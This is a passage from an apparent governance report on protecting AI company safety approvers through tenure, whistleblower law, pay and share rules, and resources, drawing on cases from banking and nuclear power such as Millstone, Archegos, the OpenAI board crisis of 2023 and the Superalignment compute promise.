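That same April, the bank began to assume that depositors would leave their money in place for longer. This lowered the interest-rate risk shown in its models, although the bank had not sold any bonds to reduce it. The Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported. A CRO might have challenged it, but the bank had broken its interest-rate limits on and off since 2017, including while it had a CRO. The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, the year of the vacancy, up from seven the year before, according to the bank's filing to shareholders, but the extra meetings evidently did not make up for weak risk management.

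An AI company's policy that gives an officer the power to approve launches could also cover vacancies in that post. If Anthropic, for instance, treated an empty RSO post as a missing approval, a vacancy would delay launches and give the chief executive a strong reason to fill it. The chief executive might then rush to appoint someone compliant, so the board would have to approve any replacement, even a temporary one.

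### Whistleblower law at nuclear plants

Tenure rules apply before a dismissal, whereas whistleblower law mostly helps workers afterwards. A worker who reports a danger and is dismissed can seek reinstatement or compensation, but has to bring a case and may wait years for the result.

The illustration from the first section shows the difference. There, a 0.2 added risk of losing a job worth $3 million cost the approver $0.6 million on average. Suppose a dismissed approver has a 30% chance of winning $2 million in court. The expected loss falls to $0.48 million, and the chance of serious harm the approver will tolerate falls from 7% to 6.4%. In the earlier example, cutting the added dismissal risk to 0.05 lowered that tolerated chance to 4.75%. These numbers are also invented, and fear of a lawsuit might make the company less likely to dismiss anyone, but an uncertain later payment is still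 a weak substitute for keeping the job.

American nuclear workers have had legal protection from retaliation since 1978. Under what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, an employer may not dismiss or otherwise penalise a worker for reporting a safety violation, refusing to take part in one or testifying about one. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A worker who wins can get reinstatement, back pay and damages.

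Under a parallel rule, 10 CFR 50.7, the NRC can fine a licensee that retaliates, or suspend or revoke its licence. The rule still allows a licensee to dismiss a worker who has raised a concern if it has legitimate grounds.

Both rules were in force when the system failed at Millstone, Northeast Utilities' three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer there, noticed that staff at one reactor routinely moved all of its fuel into the storage pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. They also started moving the fuel sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed, when it was hotter. Galatis pressed the point for years, said he was harassed for it, and petitioned the NRC in 1995. *Time* magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's own staff had known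 about the practice and let it continue.

The NRC had already fined Northeast $100,000 in 1993 for retaliating against another engineer, Paul Blanch. The fine was less than the value of one day's electricity from a large reactor. In 1996 an NRC review group concluded that Millstone had for years been an unhealthy workplace that did not tolerate dissent.

The NRC then used a much stronger penalty. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were shut, and the NRC's commissioners required a vote of their own before any could restart. In October the NRC ordered Northeast to produce a plan for handling employee concerns and to pay for an independent group to oversee it. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999; the oldest never did. A later fine of $2.1 million, a record at the time, was small compared with the cost of keeping the plant idle. The pressure worked because the NRC controlled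 permission to operate, but the NRC applied it only after individual complaints had failed for years.

### Whistleblower law for AI workers

No American agency licenses AI companies as the NRC licenses reactors, so no regulator can threaten an AI company's license if it retaliates against a whistleblower. Lawmakers have written AI whistleblower rules that resemble section 211 but have narrower coverage.

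| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff in California who assess or manage risk at a frontier developer | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees in the state | Illegal activity, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
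| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers whose contracts EU law governs | Breaches of the AI Act | Covers the AI Act from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI workers across the US, including contractors | AI security failures, illegal conduct or serious dangers | Federal bill introduced in May 2025 |

SB 53 comes closest to the safety approver's position. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that risk staff may take a concern to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on any investigation. A separate section of California's labour code protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, even if making such reports is part of the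 job. Without that provision, a company might argue that a safety approver whose job includes writing critical reports isn't blowing the whistle.

SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An approver who reports that a launch would break the framework is therefore reporting a breach of the law. An approver who thinks a launch complies with the framework but is unwise has a weaker claim to protection, and would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch creates a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Many refusals will not meet this standard, since an approver may refuse because the tests were rushed or inconclusive, without knowing that the model is dangerous.

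New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 in many ways but has no whistleblower section, so workers there rely on the state's general law. In Europe, companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen note that the promise covers demotion, negative evaluations and a hostile working environment as well as dismissal. Antoncic's transfer at Lehman shows why covering more than dismissal is useful, although the promise protects only reports to the authorities and would not cover an argument with the chief executive.

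The federal bill would give AI workers a procedure much like the nuclear one, starting with a complaint to the Department of Labor. Its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not make staff sign these rights away. If the bill does not pass before the next Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Under all these laws, it is difficult to show that a dismissal was retaliation, and more so in AI than in nuclear power. Galatis could compare what the plant did with a written safety analysis. An AI safety approver often gives an opinion on ambiguous tests, so a company that dismisses the approver can plausibly blame poor judgement. A court would then have to decide whether the approver's judgement was bad or merely inconvenient to the company, which is close to deciding how dangerous the model was.

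### Company policies and Caputo's proposal

AI companies' own policies protect people who report problems better than they protect safety officers. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint concerned the RSO. The company set no term of office for the RSO and no limit on who could remove the officer. OpenAI published a policy the same month that forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns, but management still picks the members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

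In 2024, Caputo proposed changing this at OpenAI. He pointed out that the framework then in force gave SAG members no protection from removal, and that the membership rotated yearly, which left little time to gain experience. He suggested that the board ratify appointments and that the SAG and the team that tests the models receive removal protections like those of independent government agencies. He also wanted a separate fund for their work, so that members who stood up to the chief executive would not fear for their livelihoods.

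Caputo acknowledged that this would slow decisions and divert money from beneficial products. He also noted that American courts have become hostile to independent agencies, particularly since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision that let the president dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency at will. The agencies he used as models have since become less secure, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner without stating a cause. But the court's objection concerns the president's constitutional powers, so it doesn't stop a company's board from limiting its own chief executive's powers.

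A company that promises not to dismiss the approver without a board vote could make the promise harder to break by including it in the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish. Breaking the promise might then violate the framework and expose the company to a fine. The company could still amend the framework first, but it would have to do so publicly. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, so publicity would probably deter it more than the fine would.

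### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are the hardest test so far of whether an internal protector can withstand pressure. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had more formal security than Caputo proposed for the SAG. They could dismiss the chief executive, and investors could not vote them out.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes Sam Altman's dismissal and return as chief executive of OpenAI. On 17 November the board dismissed him, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A day later, under pressure from investors and employees, it reportedly wanted him back. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless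 the directors resigned and reinstated both men. By 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, joined the new board.

Altman's supporters made the directors' position untenable without having to break any rule on removing directors. They threatened to leave, taking with them the skills that made the company valuable, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many also owned shares whose value depended on the company's survival. For-cause protection or a 14-year term would not have changed any of this. Caputo wrote in October 2024 that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left since the old board was replaced.

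However, a safety approver would usually ask much less of colleagues. Delaying one model for two months threatens fewer careers than removing a popular chief executive. An approver can also show colleagues the test results behind a refusal, whereas OpenAI's directors gave staff a one-line reason with no examples. But the approver has to keep working under a chief executive who lost nothing in the dispute and may want revenge.

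The episode suggests that internal protection needs support from someone whom the company can't replace or outbid. A bank that removes its CRO for bad reasons still answers to the same supervisor, and Northeast Utilities could not choose another NRC. Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. This would stop a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. But its directors could still face the same pressure as their predecessors in 2023, unless an outside authority could step in when they were forced out.

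### Accountability of a protected approver

An approver whom nobody can remove could spend years blocking useful models out of excessive caution, falling behind the research or neglecting the work. Supervisors had found Silicon Valley Bank's risk management too weak for a bank of its size, so changing the chief risk officer may have been the right decision, and the bank's mistake was to leave the post empty. Strong tenure would have made it slower to change the officer.

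This is a good argument against making an approver irremovable, but none of the arrangements above does that. For-cause protection allows a board to dismiss someone who neglects the job. Disputes over judgement are harder, because a frustrated chief executive can describe any refusal as incompetence. Before voting on a dismissal, a board could ask internal auditors or outside experts to review a series of the approver's past decisions, including approvals. It could also bar removal while a launch decision is pending, except for misconduct.

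A board can also keep the power to overrule an approver's refusal, provided it records its reasons, but give up the power to dismiss the approver for refusing. The approver then cannot impose a mistaken view on the company, and the directors cannot avoid responsibility by replacing the person who disagreed with them. This is less safe than a binding veto when the directors are wrong, as they were at MF Global, but it would have kept Roseman in his job while the firm's position grew, with another chance to persuade them.

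The length of the term is a similar compromise. Fourteen years, the term of a Federal Reserve governor, is far too long in a field where an expert's knowledge can go out of date in two or three. One year, the SAG's term under the framework Caputo criticised, makes the approver too easy to drop. Major models appear about every 110 days, so a single three-year term would cover roughly ten launches. That is enough for a board to judge the approver's record without one unpopular refusal determining the result.

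## Pay, bonuses and company shares

A safety officer with a secure job can still lose money by refusing a launch, through a smaller bonus or a fall in the company's share price. After 2008, bank regulators concentrated on bonuses, because the people who checked a trading desk could receive bonuses tied to its profits. Staff at AI companies often hold far more of their wealth in company shares than bank staff do, so copying the bank rules would solve only a small part of the problem.

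### Bank rules on risk officers' pay

If a bank pays its risk staff out of a trading desk's profits, a risk officer who blocks a profitable trade cuts their own bonus. The usual remedy is to pay risk and control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, set this out in its April 2009 principles. Under the more detailed standards it issued that September (FSB, 2009), a bank should judge risk and compliance staff mainly on the objectives of their own function and pay them enough to attract qualified people. The standards also call for a remuneration committee of the board to oversee the pay system and work closely with the risk committee.

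Other parts of the standards apply to all senior executives, including the chief risk officer (CRO). The bank should hold back roughly 40 to 60% of their bonus, or more for the most senior, and pay that part out over at least three years. More than half of the bonus should be in shares or something similar. Staff must also promise not to hedge their pay, for example by buying a contract that pays them if the shares fall.

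The EU's Capital Requirements Directive turned much of this into law. Article 92 requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business areas they control perform. The remuneration committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. Article 94 caps a bonus at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. It also requires all but smaller banks to defer at least 40% of large bonuses, generally for four or five years.

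Delays were longer in Britain, where until October 2025 the most senior bankers waited up to eight years for the last of a bonus. ISS Governance's *October 2025 UK Bankers’ Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) describes this as seven years of deferral and another 6 to 12 months of retention. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, regulators cut the wait to four years and let banks start paying out the most senior staff's bonuses in the first year instead of the third, which brought Britain closer to other countries. A banker may still have to repay a bonus long after receiving it, because since 2015 British regulators have required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them.

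How long to delay pay depends on how long harm takes to appear. A bad loan can take many years to fail. An AI company usually replaces a model within a year or two, but if someone steals the model or uses it to design a weapon, the harm may come much later.

American law is vaguer. Regulation YY, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), requires a large bank holding company to ensure that its chief risk officer's pay and other incentives are "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of its risks. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, applies the same requirement to the US risk officers of large foreign banks. In principle the clause covers shares as well as bonuses, but it sets no period for deferring pay and leaves supervisors to decide what pay would make an assessment less objective.

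### How a bank builds a compliant bonus

A hypothetical chief risk officer (CRO) has a salary of $2 million and a bonus of up to $1 million. At the start of the year, the remuneration committee sets three weighted goals: 50% for catching and escalating breaches of risk limits, 30% for repairing known weaknesses in the bank's risk models, and 20% for recruiting and keeping good risk staff. None of the goals is based on trading profits or loan volume. At the end of the year, the risk committee tells the remuneration committee how well the CRO met the goals. The chief executive may comment but doesn't choose the figure. The remuneration committee awards 80% of the maximum bonus, or $800,000.

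The CRO receives 40% of the $800,000 bonus, or $320,000, straight away, half of it in shares that the CRO must keep for a year. The bank pays the other $480,000 in four yearly instalments of $120,000, again half in shares. Suppose that after two instalments the auditors discover that the CRO hid a breach. The committee can cancel the unpaid $240,000 (known as malus) and claw back some of what the CRO has already received.

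Even this bonus depends partly on how the business performs. Under the FSB standards, a bank's total bonuses should shrink considerably after a poor year, so a CRO who blocked enough profitable deals could reduce everyone's bonuses, including their own. The CRO's shares would lose value too. But a bank makes thousands of loans and trades, and its share price rarely depends on any one the CRO might block.

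### The unfinished American rule

The United States came close to adopting more precise rules. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, ordered six agencies to write joint rules against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks. They had nine months from July 2010, according to bankregblog's *The third attempt at Section 956*. The agencies published a first proposal in April 2011 and, five years later, a revised one, described in the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016). The revised version would have made the largest institutions defer at least 60% of senior executives' yearly bonuses for four years. It would also have required large institutions to pay control staff for meeting their own objectives, independently of the business they oversee.

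The agencies never finished the rule they proposed in 2016. Several of them proposed the same text again in May 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join. The head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said the proposal would go no further unless every required agency signed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Some banking agencies seek to once again place restrictions on incentive compensation* (2024). By September 2025 the work had moved from the short-term to the long-term regulatory agenda, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), so a final rule is unlikely soon.

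In the meantime, the agencies relied on weaker measures, such as guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, issued jointly with other bank supervisors in 2010, advises banks to pay risk staff mainly for meeting the objectives of their own function. Anyone drafting pay standards for AI companies under the White House Accord will therefore have no finished American rule to copy. The history of section 956 also shows the risk of requiring several agencies to agree, since any one of them can stop a rule by doing nothing.

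### Why banning launch bonuses isn't enough

An AI company should ban launch bonuses for its safety approver, and it could do so in one sentence. But most of the approver's financial interest in a launch would remain.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns shares worth far more than his annual pay. His salary was $654,167 in 2025, according to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026), and his total compensation, including stock and options, was $17.96 million. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Amodei and the six other co-founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares. At the $83 price at which Anthropic (2026) offered its shares to the public in November 2026, each co-founder's holding was worth about $19.9 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce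 that by about $199 million, more than 300 times Amodei's salary.

Most employees own far less, but many have the same imbalance between pay and shares. A model launch also affects an AI company's value more than a single deal affects a bank's. A developer sells only a handful of models, and investors watch each release for signs that the company is ahead of or behind its rivals.

### What a three-month delay could cost

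Suppose investors value a private AI company at $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation after a $65 billion funding round, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The remaining numbers are invented. Investors expect $100 billion of revenue next year, including $20 billion from a new model. The safety approver delays the model by three months, so the company loses a quarter of that $20 billion, or $5 billion.

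Investors who see the delay as a one-off would lower the valuation by at most $5 billion, or about 0.5%. Others might value the company at a fixed 9.65 times next year's revenue, and would lower the valuation by 5%, or about $48 billion. The larger fall is more likely if investors expect customers to move to a rival and stay there, or if they think the approver will delay later models too.

| Who | Shares owned | Loss if valuation falls 0.5% | Loss if valuation falls 5% |
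|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who tested the model | $2m | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Director on the safety committee | $5m | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Safety approver | $20m | $100,000 | $1m |
| Co-founder with 1.5% of the company | $14.5bn | $72m | $724m |

When the approver refuses to release a model, everyone who judges it loses money, from the evaluator who runs the tests to the director who would hear the approver's appeal. A reporting line to the board is therefore less useful if the directors own many shares. The approver also has to work with colleagues whose savings have shrunk because of the refusal.

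At a private company, these losses stay on paper until the next funding round or share sale. Staff can usually sell only when the company arranges it, so an approver who refuses a launch just before a sale may reduce what hundreds of colleagues receive. OpenAI's staff were waiting for such a sale, at a valuation of about $86 billion, when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, so many of the employees who signed the letter demanding his return had a financial reason to sign, besides any loyalty to him. At a listed company, the share price can change within minutes of a refused launch being announced, and everyone can see by how much.

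### Who holds shares at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has thought carefully about this conflict, but mainly for its trustees. When it described the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it explained that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with shareholders' financial interests. The trustees, however, hold no equity in Anthropic, don't share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service, as the company repeated when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in 2026. They reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing to go public, calls them "financially disinterested". The trust elects most of the board through a special share that carries no right to the company's profits.

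However, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) normally approve launches, not the trustees. Jared Kaplan, who became RSO in 2024, is another co-founder with about 240 million shares. Anthropic has kept shares away from the trustees, who choose its directors, but the two people who decide whether a model is safe enough could each have had about $20 billion at stake.

The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity might reduce the conflict, but Dina (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* that it is not legally binding. A founder who intends to keep the pledge would still own the shares until giving them away, and would probably want the chosen charities to receive as much as possible. Even on the remaining 20% alone, a 1% fall in the share price would cost a founder about $40 million.

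The board sits between the approvers and the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so their careers don't depend on it. They could still have a stake in its share price if, like many directors, they are paid partly in shares.

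OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set no rule on what members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could own. The conflict of interest may be milder at Google DeepMind, whose staff receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet also earns money from search and advertising, so delaying one model should affect its share price less than a similar delay would affect the value of a company that sells only AI.

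### OpenAI's exit agreements

Shares can also stop an approver from speaking after leaving. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the part of their stake they had already earned.

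Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman responded to the report by writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave the company the power to cancel equity. The company could also exclude former staff from share sales, which would have left them with a stake they couldn't turn into cash.

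Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

The clause apparently worked without OpenAI ever having to use it. An approver who has lost every argument inside a company can still resign and explain why. For someone with $20 million in shares, like the approver in the first section's illustration, explaining why could have cost all $20 million, compared with $1.4 million for refusing a launch and staying. A bank's clawback takes money from people who may have caused harm, whereas OpenAI's clause threatened people who might warn about it. Any AI company that adopts clawback for its safety staff should therefore list the permitted reasons for it in the contract, and state that neither a refusal nor public criticism is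 one of them.

### Comparing the remedies

A company that wants to reduce the conflict has several options, which can be combined.

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of new shares | Stops the approver's stake from growing | Shares the approver already owns | The approver misses gains that colleagues enjoy |
| Shares locked for years | Makes brief falls in price matter less | Fear of permanently losing ground to a rival | The approver's wealth stays in one company |
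| Blind trust | Takes decisions about selling away from the approver | The original shares, until the trustee sells them | Slow if the shares are hard to sell |
| Divestment (selling everything) | Removes the direct interest in the share price | Colleagues' shares and hopes of a later job | Tax and lost gains |
| Clawback after an incident | Makes a harmful approval expensive | The cost of refusing | Needless refusals and disputes over blame |

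Paying approvers in cash instead of shares is the easiest option to introduce, and the company can keep total pay the same. But a long-serving employee may already own shares worth many times a year's salary, so the change would make the most difference for a new approver hired from outside.

Barring the approver from selling shares until, say, three years after leaving helps when a delay lowers the price only briefly. In the worked example, the approver could ignore a 0.5% fall that disappears once the model comes out. The 5% fall could last, because investors who expect the company to lose customers permanently may be right. The approver would then still be poorer when the restriction ended, and would have been unable to diversify in the meantime.

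Blind trusts offer limited protection against conflicts of interest. A trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are, but an approver who puts in $20 million of company shares knows what the trust holds on the first day. American ethics rules therefore treat federal officials as still having an interest in the assets they put in until the trustee tells them those assets are gone. That could take years at a private company that restricts share sales.

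Divestment solves the problem most completely. The government already requires it of many officials, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restricts its employees from owning licensees' shares. An AI company's approver should have to sell any shares in rivals as well as in the company, since an approver who owned rivals' shares might profit from delaying the company's model.

Selling is now simpler at Anthropic than it was when the company was private, but the approver still can't sell at will. An approver who knows that a launch is about to be delayed has inside information, and selling before the announcement could be a crime. American securities rules let approvers commit to a schedule of future sales while they have no inside information, and a company officer must then wait at least 90 days before the first sale. Tax is another obstacle. Federal officials who have to sell can often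 postpone tax on their gains if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds, but an approver at a private-sector employer can't, so the company might have to cover part of the bill.

Clawback penalizes people for bad approvals but doesn't reduce what they lose by refusing. JPMorgan used it after its 2012 losses, taking back about two years' pay from each of three people in its London operation. Ina Drew, who ran the unit, agreed to give up pay too. Trading losses are easy to measure, but if criminals used an AI model in an attack, people could argue for years about how much the model had helped and whether the approver should have foreseen it.

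An approver who could lose years of pay whenever anything went wrong would also have a strong reason to refuse harmless models. It would be fairer to take pay back for misconduct, such as hiding a test result or skipping a required evaluation, than for an honest judgement that turned out badly. Anthropic, as a listed company, must already have a clawback policy under SEC rules, but those rules apply only when a company corrects its accounts, not when its model harms someone.

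The most sensible combination for a single senior approver is probably divestment, a high cash salary and some deferred cash that the board can withhold for misconduct. Forcing the dozens or hundreds of evaluators below them to sell their shares would be expensive and unpopular. Longer lock-up periods and a ban on bonuses tied to launches would be more realistic for that group.

### Arguments for letting approvers own shares

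The best argument against divestment is that shareholders also lose money in disasters, as they did in the first section's illustration. BP lost about half its market value in the weeks after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began in April 2010, so shareholders who thought ahead had good reason to want safe wells.

Company shares are a crude way to encourage caution in the person who approves launches. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much damage the company does to other people. A delay is also almost certain to cost them money soon, while a disaster may never happen. Deferred cash is better suited. A sum due in five years keeps its value if a launch slips by three months, but the board can withhold it from an approver who concealed a danger. This works only if the board committee that controls the money stops the chief executive from using it to punish an approver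 for refusing a launch.

Another objection is that colleagues may take low pay as a sign that the approver doesn't matter. Some studies of banks measure a CRO's influence by comparing the CRO's pay with that of other executives. The FSB had a similar worry when it asked for pay high enough to attract experienced people. But a company can pay its approver in cash instead of shares without paying less. An AI company that would otherwise grant its approver $4 million of shares a year can easily afford to pay that sum as salary.

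The hope of a huge gain is much harder to replace. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion about 14 months later. Someone who exchanged $4 million of shares for cash at the earlier valuation would have missed out on tens of millions of dollars. Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. A talented researcher might reasonably prefer a job with shares, at the same company or a rival, and the approver's post could then go to someone less able to judge a model.

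Anthropic's trustees have accepted such terms, but they work part-time and most have careers elsewhere. A full-time approver would give up more. Candidates could include people who have already made money from AI shares and sold them. They would know the technology and have less need for more money, although they might still have close friends at the company.

A researcher who would not give up new shares for a whole career may be willing to do so for a fixed term of three years. However, the approver might then be lenient with the company towards the end of the term, hoping for a generous share grant in the next job. To prevent this, the board could agree the terms of any later job before the approver starts, so that the chief executive cannot offer more in return for a favourable decision.

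## Budgets, staff, computing power and time

A safety approver with a secure job, a reporting line to the board and no company shares can still approve a dangerous model if they lack the means to find out that it is dangerous. A chief executive who can't dismiss the approver can limit testing by leaving two posts on the evaluation team empty or scheduling the tests for the week before the launch. Both look like ordinary management, so the approver would struggle to prove that either was a punishment.

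### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose among projects, some of them disastrous, and at first neither knows which. The boss investigates and learns the answer with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. The boss picks the project if she has learned the answer. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests overlap enough, because that is a better bet than choosing blindly. The boss therefore really decides in a share *E* of cases, and the subordinate in a share (1 − *E*) × *e*.

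An approver has the same formal right over a model's launch as the development team's boss would have. Suppose the team understands its model's risks 90% of the time and the approver's own staff do so 60% of the time. In practice, the approver then decides 60% of launches and the team decides 36%. In the other 4%, nobody knows enough and the model stays unreleased. If the company cuts the approver's staff and testing time until they understand the risks only 20% of the time, the team decides 72% of launches, although the approver still signs off on every one.

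Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that affect how much real authority subordinates have. An AI company that releases models quickly creates both. Aghion and Tirole also point out that subordinates with real authority show more initiative. That is a good reason to let developers choose what to build, but not to let them decide whether it is safe.

### What bank rules require

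The Basel Committee's governance text makes the board responsible for ensuring that the risk department has enough staff and money. The chief risk officer (CRO) should have access to any information the job requires, and the risk staff should know the bank's markets and products as well as risk methods. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's budget and pay. This stops the chief executive from quietly punishing a difficult CRO through the annual budget, at least if the directors ask what the money has to cover.

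EU law requires banks to have a risk function with sufficient authority, stature and resources. In the United States, the OCC's heightened standards place the chief risk executive one level below the chief executive, because a junior officer finds it hard to contradict the head of a profitable division. Neither set of rules specifies a minimum number of staff or share of spending, so supervisors have to judge what is sufficient, often after something has gone wrong.

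In 2013 the Basel Committee published principles on risk data, asking the largest banks to produce figures that are accurate, complete and prompt, even in a crisis. Ten years later it found that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) explains how the bank, then one of Switzerland's two biggest, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when a single client defaulted. The report is based on an investigation by the law firm Paul, Weiss for a committee of directors.

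Archegos invested the private fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos if certain shares rose and Archegos paid the bank if they fell. Archegos left a deposit, called margin, in case it couldn't pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the margin on these swaps from an average of 20% of their value to 7.5%. The dollar amount stayed fixed for the life of each swap, so if the shares doubled in price, the margin fell to 3.75% of the swap's value.

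One risk team worked inside the business and set the margin. A separate credit risk team, independent of the business, limited how much the bank could lose. Its two main measures were potential exposure (an estimate of the loss if Archegos defaulted) and the loss in a simulated market crash.

| Date | Archegos's position | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure more than ten times the $20m limit | The business said it was comfortable with the margin |
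| July 2020 | Simulated crash loss of $828m, against a limit of $250m | The teams discussed higher margins but never introduced them |
| September 2020 | Nearly twice the crash limit, even in a milder simulated crash | The bank kept using the milder crash until February |
| Early 2021 | Still over both limits | The bank lowered Archegos's credit rating but raised the limits to $50m and $500m |

The bank had been cutting costs. Of the 94 managing directors in its risk division in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, and about 80% of the new ones were promoted internally. When the head of the business's own risk team died in 2020, executives replaced him with a salesman who had handled the Archegos account and had never worked in risk. The team's Archegos analyst covered about 100 clients. A credit risk director in Europe said his American colleagues had far too few resources for the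 problems they faced.

The credit risk team's main system showed the total size of a client's portfolio but not the individual positions, so the team had to ask the business to run any special stress test. Risk committees saw figures that were four to six weeks old. The business also failed to fund a roughly $150,000 fix that would have recalculated the margin as share prices moved, although Archegos would have had to agree to the change.

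In September 2020 the credit risk analyst for Archegos told his supervisor that the business's risk team was understaffed and had lost the people who would push back. They both raised this with the team, which replied that it was making progress. A new oversight committee discussed Archegos that month, set no deadline for fixing the breaches, and didn't discuss it again until 8 March 2021.

In February the credit risk team proposed demanding another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. The business objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit there. Around the same time, engineers told the head of the business's risk team that the bank's existing rules for Archegos's other account would require $3 billion more. The investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure on to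 the credit risk team. In mid-March both teams approved paying $2.4 billion back to Archegos. The bank's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March, two days before the default.

More staff alone might not have prevented the loss. The investigators concluded that the bank's systems had identified the danger and that its staff had enough information to act. Seniority probably mattered more than the number of staff. Junior employees had warned about Archegos, but the senior risk staff did not back them with any urgency, and many experienced people had left. An AI company could make the same mistake by replacing five veteran evaluators with five new graduates and reporting no change in headcount.

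Credit Suisse's own directors commissioned the report, and it may be incomplete. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, a commentary in Risk.net, criticised the report for omitting an American rule that requires a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review its risk reports every quarter. It remained unclear who at Credit Suisse was responsible for these reviews.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

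AI evaluators also need computing power, because they may have to run a model thousands of times to find out what it can do. They compete for it with the teams that train models and serve customers. A team at OpenAI did not get the computing power that the company had publicly promised it.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to research how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". About six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to that amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. In May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people.

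One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, and its total then doubled every year. OpenAI could have claimed to be keeping its promise by giving the team either 20 units a year or 5. With 20 units, the team's share of the company's computing power would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. With 5 units, it would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

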